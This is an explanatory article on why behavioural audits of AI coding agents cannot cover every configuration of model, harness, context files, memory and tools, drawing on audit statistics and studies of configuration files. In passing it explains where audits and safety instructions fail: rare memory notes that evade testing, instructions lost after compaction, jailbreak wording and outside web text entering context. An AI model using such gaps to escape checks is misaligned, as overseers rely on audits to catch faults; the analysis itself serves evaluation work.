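# Auditing the configuration space of agentic AI systems: why exhaustive behavioural audits are hard when agents have tools, memory and prompts

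## What an agent's configuration is and what a behavioural audit claims

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model can only turn text into text. The software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), carries out the actions that the model requests, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results so that the model can write its next step. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and read the source code of eleven harnesses to see what they contain. All eleven address the same seven problems: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, sub-agents, and ways for users to extend the system. The harnesses vary widely in size. The smallest has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command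 line, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools.

A configuration is one complete set of the choices made in setting up an agent: its model, harness version, instructions, tools, memory contents and permissions. All the configurations an agent could run in make up its configuration space. An auditor observes the agent in some of them and draws conclusions about the rest. How far the auditor can generalise depends on how the parts work together when the agent runs.

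### One coding agent, one bug

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows Claude Code through a small job and gives representative sizes in tokens, the word fragments that models read. The user's request, to fix a web service that turns people away just after it renews their login, is 45 tokens long. Before the user types it, the harness has put about 7,850 tokens into the context, the complete input to a single call of the model.

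Then the loop starts. The model answers each call with either a final message or a request for a tool, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's rival agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and calls the model again with the longer text. In the login example, the model requests four source files and a search, explains the fault, edits two files and runs the tests. The table lists everything that enters the context along the way. In the table, a context file (here CLAUDE.md) is a text file of instructions that the harness loads in each session. A skill is a folder of instructions that the agent loads when it judges them relevant. An MCP server is an outside program that offers tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

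| What enters the context | Tokens | Who wrote it | What brings it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with core instructions on behaviour and tool use | 4,200 | Anthropic, as harness vendor | Start of session |
| Memory notes | 680 | The model, in earlier sessions | Start of session |
| Working folder, operating system | 280 | The harness, from the user's machine | Start of session |
| Names of tools on MCP servers | 120 | The servers' developers | Start of session |
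| One-line descriptions of skills | 450 | The skills' authors | Start of session |
| Personal CLAUDE.md | 320 | The user | Start of session |
| Project CLAUDE.md | 1,800 | The project's team | Start of session |
| The request | 45 | The user | The user types it |
| Four source files and search results | 7,500 | The project's programmers | The model requests them |
| Two rules for particular kinds of file | 670 | The project's team | The model opens a matching file |
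| Analysis, edits and closing summary | 2,200 | The model | The model's own output |
| Reports from a code formatter | 220 | The formatting program | A setting runs it after each edit |
| Test results | 1,200 | The project's test programs | The model runs the tests |

By the end, the context holds about 19,700 tokens. The user typed 45 of them and has seen little of the rest. None of the startup text appears on the screen, and a 2,400-token source file appears as a one-line notice.

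In this example Anthropic is both the model's developer and the harness vendor, which obscures the division between what each supplies. Bolin's account of Codex shows this division more clearly. OpenAI's server supplies a system message that the harness does not control. The harness supplies the list of tools and the main instructions, then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions from the user's settings file, project instructions gathered from several places, a note on the working folder and finally the user's message. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

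Neither walkthrough opens a web page, but a page would enter the context the same way as a source file. If the agent looked up the login library's documentation, the harness would append the page's text to the context, and someone outside the project would have written part of the model's input.

Permissions work partly through text and partly through code. Codex tells the model which folders it may write to and when to ask the user first, and a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's machine, limits the commands the model runs. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Adding a server therefore changes both what the agent can do and what restrains it.

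### What is settled before a run and what is not

An auditor can record much of an agent's configuration before it starts, including the model, the harness version, the context files, the settings, the list of tools and the notes in memory. Much of this is in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) count eight configuration mechanisms across five coding tools.

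The rest of the configuration is set only as the agent works. In the login example, the two rules loaded because the model happened to open files that matched them. If it had looked elsewhere first, it would have edited the code without those rules, or with others. Claude Code lists each skill in one line and loads the full text only when the model or the user invokes it. By default, it treats the detailed descriptions of MCP tools the same way. The tool list can also change during a run, since an MCP server can announce a new set of tools.

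Memory is partly fixed before a run and partly determined during it. The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, distinguishes memory, which can be stored on disk and loaded later, from context, which is whatever is in the model's current input. The notes on disk exist before the run, but which of them reach the model may depend on a fixed rule (Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever comes first) or on a search the harness runs for the current question.

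When a long session nears the context limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then reloads the project's main context file from disk, but a rule tied to a particular folder stays out of the context until the model opens a matching file again. A safety instruction can therefore remain unchanged in the project for a whole run but be missing from the model's input for half of it, and an auditor who checked only the files would not notice.

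Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes what an agent could do, which a declared configuration can show, from what it did, which only the record of a run shows. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's document agent has a tool for sending email to any address and a configured approval step. Those two facts show what the agent was able to do in March, but not whether it sent any email.

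### Three claims an audit can make

A behavioural audit judges an agent by what it does in test runs, not by inspecting the model's internals. According to the notes *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs each model it tests through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A second model sets the system prompt, acts as the user and makes up the tool results, and a third scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions such as honesty. The sessions use many invented configurations, and the scores are taken to describe the model in general.

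Whether they can stand for so much depends on which of three claims the auditor means to make:

- *About the runs:* this configuration behaved well in these runs.
- *About the configuration:* this configuration behaves well.
- *About the agent:* this agent behaves well however anyone configures it.

The claim about the runs is a statement of history, and it is harder to support than it looks. Zhao's firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this checkable, Zhao has the auditor fix four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. A claim like "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against any record. The firm's narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a named policy.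 If the log of approvals is complete, one email without the required approval contradicts this claim. Supporting it takes much more, because the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the record. The agent's own log cannot supply that evidence, because a log with an omitted entry looks the same as a complete log of a month in which that email was never sent.

The auditor has to use the runs to predict how the configuration will behave. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a configuration that passes a test once could fail it on a repeat. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, therefore treats a single run as one draw from a distribution and repeats each test. Repetition accounts for chance in the model's output, but it doesn't show how the configuration would handle tasks the auditor never set. Even on those tasks, though, the configuration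 is the same one the auditor tested.

The claim about the agent covers configurations that nobody has run. Zhao lists whether results transfer to a new deployment among the things that an evaluation's records cannot establish, and demonstrates this on a small scale with a tool that flags agents holding more privileges than their task needs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool's rules scored 0.654 over 1,187 configurations pooled from six sources, but 0.411 on one source and 0.961 on another. A buyer whose agents resemble neither source learns little from the pooled score.

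Yet most readers of an audit want the claim about the agent, because they will run a different configuration from the one audited. Each company that buys a coding agent will add its own context files, connect its own servers and set its own permissions. Even a customer who copied the audited configuration exactly would soon depart from it, because the memory file changes as the agent works. Regulators are in a similar position, since the EU AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they reach the market, which for an agent means before most of its users have configured it.

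Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, define an audit as a measurement of how well an agent would perform under the conditions of its intended deployment. This is narrower than a claim about the agent "however anyone configures it", because it covers only the conditions that will occur in deployment, but it still extends beyond the tests. Their mathematics shows how far test results can support such a claim. Suppose situation *s* and action *a* occur together with frequency *q(s,a)* in an auditor's logs and *d(s,a)* in deployment. The auditor can correct for the difference by giving each logged result the weight *d(s,a)/q(s,a)*, so that pairs under-represented in the logs count for more. If *q* is small relative to *d*, the weight is large and the estimate is unreliable. If *q* is zero and *d* is not, there is no result to weight, and further logs from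 the same source will never provide one. Li and colleagues call the thinly covered regions audit blind spots, and their method uses a limited budget of extra trials to test them.

They tested it on a grid world, a simulated moon landing and driving data, not on language models, but the same reasoning applies if configurations replace situations. Ten thousand clean runs with an empty memory file are no evidence of how the agent behaves with a full one, unless the auditor has a separate reason to think that memory makes no difference. Much of the disagreement over auditing agents is about whether such reasons exist.

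### Where the method comes from

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) trace behavioural audits to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Because the applicants otherwise match, a difference in replies suggests that the name caused it. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way and outlined five designs, including the "sock puppet" audit, in which programs pose as users.

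They also considered reading the platform's code, but expected to learn little from it. No single line of a discriminatory program will show that it discriminates, and bad behaviour may arise only when an algorithm meets particular data. Their example was Reddit, whose ranking code was partly public, yet expert programmers still disagreed about what it did. One way they investigated was to feed it data and observe the results. Reading an agent's code has the same limits, because the agent's behaviour comes from a model together with whatever is in its context.

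Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used this design in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They created accounts on Google and Bing that differed in one feature, ran identical queries from each and compared the results. The comparison was difficult because even identical accounts can receive different results if the index has just changed, different data centres handled the queries, or the company is running an experiment. Earlier searches can also affect later ones. A search for "hawaii" followed by one for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters returned the chain's shops in Hawaii. To measure this noise, they added a control account identical to another account and compared the results of the two. Only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address changed the results by more than this noise.

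Later auditors kept the pairing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) ran two automated accounts side by side, one as a control and one with the feature under study. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents to run the accounts, on the grounds that scripted users behave too predictably to represent the range of real ones. Hagar applies the technique to the agents themselves with TRACE, a software package that changes one component of a baseline configuration, such as a line of memory, and holds the rest constant.

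Agent audits inherit from this tradition a good method for finding out whether one attribute makes a difference. The method was designed to catch wrongdoing, and for that a single solid difference is enough. Claiming that an agent behaves well in every configuration requires showing that bad behaviour is absent across all the attributes and their combinations, but a matched pair tests only one attribute against one background. Agents also differ from the targets of earlier audits. The housing audits estimated discrimination across a population of landlords, while an audit of Google has a single target. An agent is a single product with a population of configurations, so auditors must again ask how common the bad cases are.

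Views differ on how auditors should handle configurations that nobody has run. The most pessimistic is that no audit can cover them all, so a clean result should not be treated as a verdict on the agent in general. A more practical view is that auditors should test the configurations people use and ignore those that are merely possible. Others, borrowing from software testing, hold that a small set is enough if the auditor designs it well, for instance so that every pair of settings appears together at least once. A statistical view is that auditors should estimate how often bad behaviour occurs instead of trying to show that it never does. The last view is that auditing must continue after release, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) accordingly sets out what an agent's records must contain before an audit of its deployed behaviour can reach a defensible verdict.

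## The view that no audit can cover every configuration

In March 2026, thirty experts from universities, industry and government spent three days in Valencia listing the security and privacy problems that AI agents raise. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Conventional assurance assumes that software which behaves well in one tested configuration will do the same in use, but this assumption does not hold for agents. In the view of Jenkins and colleagues, agents cannot be tested as deterministic systems because of how they are designed, and better testing methods will not change this. They conclude that certifying an agent once is not enough.

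Anthropic (2025) reported a similar difficulty when it released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models. It said that the possible behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand. Petri's first trial ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models. Automation raises the number of tests, but on the pessimistic view no achievable number would be enough. The argument for this view starts with the number of possible settings, then adds free text, events during the run and chance.

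### Counting the settings

Galster and colleagues found eight configuration mechanisms in coding tools: context files, settings files, skills, sub-agents, commands (shortcuts for stored prompts), hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work), rules and MCP servers. If each is either on or off, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which an auditor could test in an afternoon. Some tools offer fewer mechanisms. Codex had five when Galster and colleagues checked, which gives 32 combinations.

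But the last mechanism can be set in more than two ways. Suppose a company approves twenty MCP servers and lets each employee connect any selection of them. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 selections, and multiplying by 256 gives 268,435,456 settings. A twenty-first server would double the total. All of these settings still have empty files and the same model, harness version and permissions.

People who tune agents for performance also have too many configurations to test. *Evolving Excellence* (2025) describes a configuration space that mixes natural language, discrete choices and continuous parameters, and rules out exhaustive search because testing one candidate can take minutes to hours. At ten minutes each, running all 268 million settings once would take one machine about 5,100 years. Tuning is still easier than auditing, because a tuner can stop at the first setting that works well enough,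 while an auditor who wants to show that no setting is dangerous cannot stop early.

In some agents, software rather than a person sets the configuration. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a small program to choose the workflow, tools, prompts and token budget for each query. An agent built this way could run in many configurations in a day.

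### Free text and the events of a run

A tester can try both positions of a switch. For a numerical setting such as a time limit, a tester can try the smallest and largest values and a few near any threshold. Context files and memory notes are harder to cover because nobody can list the sensible ones or tell in advance which of them lie near a point where behaviour changes. The project's CLAUDE.md in the login example was 1,800 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, although almost all of them are gibberish.

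This matters because differences in text can change a model's behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) collects evidence of this, including jailbreaks, which are prompts chosen to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that even changing the format of a test can shift measured safety by about 5–20 percentage points. A team's notes on how to build its software are not a jailbreak, and most such notes are probably harmless. Still, jailbreaks show that a model can refuse a request under almost every text an auditor tries and comply under another.

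The agent's choices during a run add further possibilities. If it chooses among ten actions at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 30 trillion years. Ten actions and thirty steps are both modest assumptions. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and a single action may be any command the model can write.

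An early step can affect all the later ones. In an example from Huo and colleagues, an agent misunderstands its instruction at the first step, and nobody notices until it is stuck in an infinite loop. The agent's context also depends on the outside world. A search can return a different page tomorrow, and the agent's own actions can alter a database that it reads later. Auditors can keep these conditions fixed by using invented tool results, but then they test only one state of the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reliance on outdated information as an example of a fault that may appear only in real use.

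### How many clean runs exclude a rare failure

Even with one configuration, one task and a world that never changes, the model's output still varies from run to run. Let the agent fail with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After seeing *n* clean runs, the auditor can reject every value of *p* that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

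(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about three divided by the number of clean runs.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to calculate that claiming damage occurs less than 1% of the time takes a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions.

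Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. The table multiplies this requirement by the two counts of settings.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs for one configuration | Clean runs for 256 | Clean runs for 268 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 76,800 | 81 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 768,000 | 805 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.7 million | 8.1 trillion |

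A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not an especially strict limit, since a company that ran such an agent 10,000 times a day could expect ten failures a day. Yet Anthropic's 2,300 sessions per model, which were spread over many invented configurations, would not be enough to exclude that rate for even one configuration. *NetConfArena* (2026), which tests agents on setting up computer networks, ran 480 tasks on each of eight combinations of model and thinking mode, for a total of 3,840 runs. If one combination had completed all 480 tasks without a failure, that would have excluded only failure rates above 1 in 160.

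The 95% confidence in the last column applies to each configuration separately, so an auditor who wants to be confident about all of them together needs more runs. If every configuration failed once in 1,000 runs, about 5% of them, or 13 million, would still produce 3,000 clean runs by luck. To keep the chance of even one such false pass below 5%, the auditor would need about 22,400 clean runs per configuration.

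On the other hand, the column overstates the work needed if a weaker claim is enough. An auditor could do 3,000 runs, each with a new configuration drawn at random. If none of them failed, that would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the average failure rate, however large the space. People who want to estimate how often bad behaviour occurs start from this result. But even with an average that low, 268,000 configurations could fail every time.

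An auditor also can't infer much about repeated use from a bound on single attempts without knowing what carries over between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous abilities in which the auditor divides a task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The auditor wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of the agent completing the whole task in deployment is at most 1 in 100. The test results support that claim for up to 169 deployment attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. An agent that saves its progress in memory may be closer to the second case, so switching memory on could change how many attempts an old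 test result covers.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the prepared states as from the states it reaches in deployment, whatever has happened beforehand. The tests do not check this assumption.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies how audits can miss faults when test conditions differ from those in use. If the condition that triggers a fault occurs in a fraction ε of tests, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to encounter it at least once with probability 1 − η. For η = 0.05, this is about 3/ε tests, which is the rule of three again.

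However, the rule covers only the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose a certain kind of memory note makes an agent fail every time, and appears in 1 in 10,000 tests but in half of one company's runs. A thousand random tests would miss the note 90% of the time. Srivastava proves that in a case like this, no method that estimates the company's risk from those tests can guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points. The proof assumes the worst case, where the agent shows no sign of the fault unless the note is present. A fault that also showed weak signs in other runs would be easier to find.

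### When different configurations count as the same

Ordinary software has configuration and input spaces just as large. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and programmers test it with a handful. They can do so because they can see from the code which inputs it handles the same way. If an online shop charges postage on orders below €50, orders of €20 and €30 run through the same lines of code, so a tester tries one amount on each side of the threshold and the threshold itself. Testers can then measure how much of the code remains untried, for example by using branch coverage, the share of a program's forks that the tests have taken in each direction.

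Multiplying 3,000 runs by the number of configurations ignores all such knowledge, because it assumes the auditor learns nothing about one configuration from testing the others. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the related argument that when an event has not yet occurred, analysts should include what they already know instead of relying on a deliberately cautious bound. An auditor who has watched a thousand similar configurations behave well knows something about the next one, provided there is good reason to call them similar.

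For some agent configurations, the reason is as good as in the shop. Half of the 268 million settings have the MCP mechanism switched off, so the choice among twenty servers is irrelevant and those 134 million settings reduce to 128. Establishing this requires no test of the model, because the harness's code shows that the model receives the same input and tools whichever servers are chosen. The same reasoning applies to the part of a Claude Code notes file beyond the loading limit, at least until the model opens the file itself.

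Context files are a less certain case. Galster and colleagues found 497 references in which one context file did little more than point to another, most often from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md. If the harness replaces the pointer with the other file's text, a project with the pointer gives the model nearly the same input as a project with the full text. But some of these pointers are sentences telling the model to read the other file. Whether the two projects are equivalent then depends on whether the model follows that instruction, which can't be determined from the harness's code.

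Code can also make configurations equivalent for one property, even when the agent behaves differently in other ways. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing the deterministic parts of an agent, such as its tools and memory store, like ordinary software, for example by checking whether one user can read another's memory. If an agent can send email only through a tool that rejects every address outside the firm, all possible context files, memory notes and sequences of actions are equivalent for the property "sends no email outside the firm". The auditor has to examine the address check and confirm that the agent has no other way to send email, but doesn't need 3,000 runs for each configuration.

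The best reply to the pessimistic argument is to put certain actions behind hard-coded rules while leaving the agent's other decisions flexible. Jenkins and colleagues themselves suggest this and see promise in it. But a rule protects only the route it controls, and an agent that gains a command line or a new MCP server may gain another way to send email. There is also no such rule for many of the properties that auditors care about, such as whether the agent's summary of a document is honest.

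For honesty and similar properties, the auditor has to argue that the model itself treats different texts alike, but the model has no readable branches that would show this. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough, and teams choose their own edge cases, samples of past runs and acceptable failure rates.

One method they suggest borrowing from software engineering is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between runs instead of comparing each output with a correct answer. An auditor might reword a rule without changing its meaning, or swap the order of two unrelated skills, and check that the agent's behaviour stays the same. A clear difference shows that the two versions are not equivalent. Finding no difference supports equivalence for the pairs tested, though each version needs enough runs to rule out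 luck.

Another approach defines the classes in advance. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) groups test cases for tool calls by mechanism, position and scenario, and counts a case as new if existing tests lack its value on any one of the three. Two values count as different if a safety rule written for one would not transfer to the other. This replaces an endless supply of cases with a finite list of classes, and it can reveal gaps in a set of tests. But a language model assigns the classes from descriptions of the cases, and the agent being tested may behave differently in two cases that the model puts in the same class.

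Auditors can still reasonably expect some similarity in behaviour across configurations, because a model that responded unpredictably to every change of wording would be useless for the ordinary work people now give it. How far they can rely on this similarity depends on measuring how much configuration changes behaviour. Designed test sets such as covering arrays depend on the narrower assumption that failures arise from a few settings at a time. Either assumption could hold for one kind of failure and not for another.

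### What Rice's theorem shows

Some papers argue that a complete audit is mathematically impossible, relying on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that, for any such property, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

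No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes the user's files. Suppose one could. For any program that leaves files alone, we could write a second program that runs the first to its end and then deletes everything. The second program deletes files exactly when the first one finishes, so the checker could determine whether the first one ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

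*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to advanced AI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour on all inputs. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with an environment by treating the agent, its task and all random events as one program whose output is the history of the interaction.

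The theorem is correct, but it rules out a single method that works for every program, whereas an auditor has one agent to examine. Many individual programs are easy to judge. Anyone who reads a one-line program that prints the date can see that it deletes no files. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that raises false alarms but never misses a dangerous program.

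The proof also depends on programs that may run forever, but agents in practice have limits. NetConfArena stops each run after 20 turns. The context has a maximum length, and a harness can put a time limit on every command the agent starts. With such limits, every run ends and the number of possible inputs is finite, so an auditor could in principle try them all. The remaining difficulty is the size of the configuration space, which does not depend on Rice's theorem.

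*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, but decidable and NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which process each input in a fixed number of steps. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it does not show that a particular network is hard to check.

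*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and concludes that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align arbitrary ones afterwards. The email tool is a modest example of this approach. Its address check is simple enough that an auditor can prove what it will do with any address, whatever text the model has read. But whether the emails it lets through are truthful depends on the model's behaviour, which the auditor still has to check with test runs.

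## The view that audits should follow the configurations people use

A coding agent with twenty approved servers has 268 million possible settings, but most of them have probably never been run. A failure in a configuration that nobody uses does no harm. On this view, an auditor should first find out which configurations people use, and the audit should describe those. This fits Li and colleagues' definition of an audit as a measurement under the conditions of intended deployment. It could also save a lot of work, because if nearly everyone chooses from a few settings, a few hundred tests might cover most of what people do.

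Coding agents are the easiest case to study because developers keep much of an agent's configuration in files next to their code, and many publish both on the code-sharing site GitHub. Software engineering researchers have counted and read these files to learn how programmers set up agents, and auditors can use their figures too.

### Which mechanisms developers use

The most detailed count is by Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*. They started with 37,249 GitHub repositories that dated from before 2024, had at least two contributors and were still active in mid-2025. They removed those that had become unavailable, lacked a README or had one that was not in English, which left 36,184. They used GPT-5.2 to classify the projects from their READMEs, and it classified 32,564 as properly engineered, based on signs such as tests or installation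 instructions. They then searched these projects for file names such as CLAUDE.md and found configuration for an AI coding tool in 2,923, or 9%.

Those numbers come from the version of the paper presented at a conference in July 2026, which describes GitHub as it was in February. The version titled *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* reports 2,853 repositories and 497 pointers from one context file to another, while the conference version reports 518 pointers. Both versions cover the same five tools and eight mechanisms. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the total of 2,853 repositories.

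The table gives the conference version's figures for four of the tools. Only four repositories could be attributed to the fifth, Codex, because it reads AGENTS.md, which several other tools also read. Another 528 repositories contained AGENTS.md but nothing specific to any tool, so it is unclear which agent their developers use.

| Mechanism | Tools that read it from the repository | Claude Code (1,305 repositories) | Copilot (957) | Cursor (327) | Gemini (178) |
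|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context files | 5 | 94.6% | 98.6% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| Settings | 4 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 11.0% | 61.2% |
| Commands | 3 | 11.3% | 2.2% | 19.0% | 8.4% |
| Skills | 5 | 9.6% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Rules | 2 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 72.8% | 6.7% |
| Sub-agents | 3 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| MCP servers | 4 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| Hooks | 4 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

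The percentages cover every configuration file in a repository, including files for other tools. That is why 8% of the Claude Code repositories have rules, even though Galster and colleagues do not list rules as a Claude Code mechanism.

Context files are the most common mechanism, appearing in 2,631 of the 2,923 repositories (90%), often with no other mechanism. Skills appear in 158 repositories (5%) and sub-agents in 131 (4%), and repositories that have either typically have only two. Most skills are simpler than the format allows. Of the 601 that Galster and colleagues found, 514 consisted of the instruction file alone, and only 47 included scripts for the agent to run.

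The two large exceptions in the table, Cursor's rules and Gemini's settings, reflect differences between the tools. Cursor was one of the first to offer rules, and many of its users write them instead of a context file.

Galster and colleagues also measured which mechanisms occur together, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value for settings and hooks was 0.36, mainly because developers usually define hooks inside a settings file. Hooks and skills have no such technical link, but their value was still 0.24. The value for settings and skills was 0.15, and sub-agents tended to appear alongside settings, skills and MCP servers. The rarer mechanisms therefore seem to cluster in a minority of heavily configured projects.

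The group later described a larger collection in *A dataset of agentic AI coding tool configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026). They found configuration files in 4,738 of 36,710 engineered projects, or 13%. The two samples differ, so the rise from 9% is only a rough sign of growth. The dataset is useful to auditors mainly because it includes the full text of 18,167 configuration files and a record of 148,519 commits, or saved changes, that an AI tool helped to write.

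### What the files contain

People use few distinct configurations if we count only which mechanisms each project has. A majority of Claude Code projects probably have a context file and none of the rarer mechanisms. But context files contain free text, so projects with the same mechanisms can still differ, and Galster and colleagues found 4,854 of these files.

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code and about 335 for Codex, but lengths varied widely. One project's file had 21 lines in three sections, and another's had 329 lines in 74. Three inspectors sorted the contents of 332 files into 16 categories. Of these files, 75.9% explained how to run tests, 70.8% gave coding details and 68.1% described the software's architecture, but only 14.8% dealt with security and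 14.5% with performance.

About 85% of these projects leave security to the model, the harness and whoever reviews the code, so an auditor who adds a careful paragraph on security to every test is testing an unusual configuration.

The files also change often. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% had more than one commit. Successive changes to Claude Code and Codex files typically came about a day apart. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every tool. In a sample of 100 changes that inspectors read, 92 altered the instructions and 8 were only tidying. Developers mostly add instructions and seldom remove them, so an old project's file is likely to be longer than a new one's. Skills change in substance too. Of the revisions Wang and colleagues studied, 55% altered a rule or procedure.

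Two studies looked for faults in configuration files. In one of them, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) drew six "smells", the software engineering term for patterns that suggest poor quality, from 14 online articles. They checked 100 context files from popular projects and found at least one smell in 91. The most common, in 62 files, was repeating style rules that a formatting program already enforces. Forty-two files had 200 lines or more, and 35 included instructions useful only for a few tasks. The total of 91 may be slightly high, because a language model detected four of the smells and a manual check rejected 24 of its findings. Contradictions were the hardest to detect, with 16 of 28 confirmed. In one confirmed case, a file told the agent to put new components in one folder and, a few lines later, in a different one.

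Skills look even worse by this kind of measure. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) checked 238 skill files from a public marketplace for 26 smells and found at least one in 237 of them, with an average of 10.5 per file. However, 20 of the 26 smells are omissions, so a short skill for a simple job can have a dozen without containing any wrong instructions. The most common smell, found in 94% of files, was the lack of anything to discourage the agent from skipping required steps. The skill had no provision for asking a human in 77% of files, and no guardrail against inappropriate or impossible tasks in 67%. Among the 142 files with more than one version, authors seldom removed a smell.

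Both lists come from published advice on writing such files, and neither study measured whether the smells make agents behave worse. The studies do show that the files in use break most of that advice, so test configurations with short, consistent and well-organised files would not represent them.

### Whether the files change what an agent does

If the text of a context file did not affect behaviour, the auditor could pick any one file and ignore the thousands of others. Several experiments offer evidence on whether it does, but their results seem to conflict.

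McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code follows an instruction in its context file to begin every function it writes or changes with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. When the instruction was at the top of a 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions.

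McMillan then varied the file across 1,650 sessions. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file, a difference that chance could explain. Adding a second file that contradicted the instruction made no detectable difference (64.1% with it, 63.7% without). Nor did moving the instruction within the file or spreading the other guidance over several files, although effects smaller than about six percentage points could have gone undetected. These results cast doubt on two of dos Santos and colleagues' smells, excessive length and contradiction, at least for an instruction this simple.

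The coding task affected compliance more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session. However, McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it did not hold for every task.

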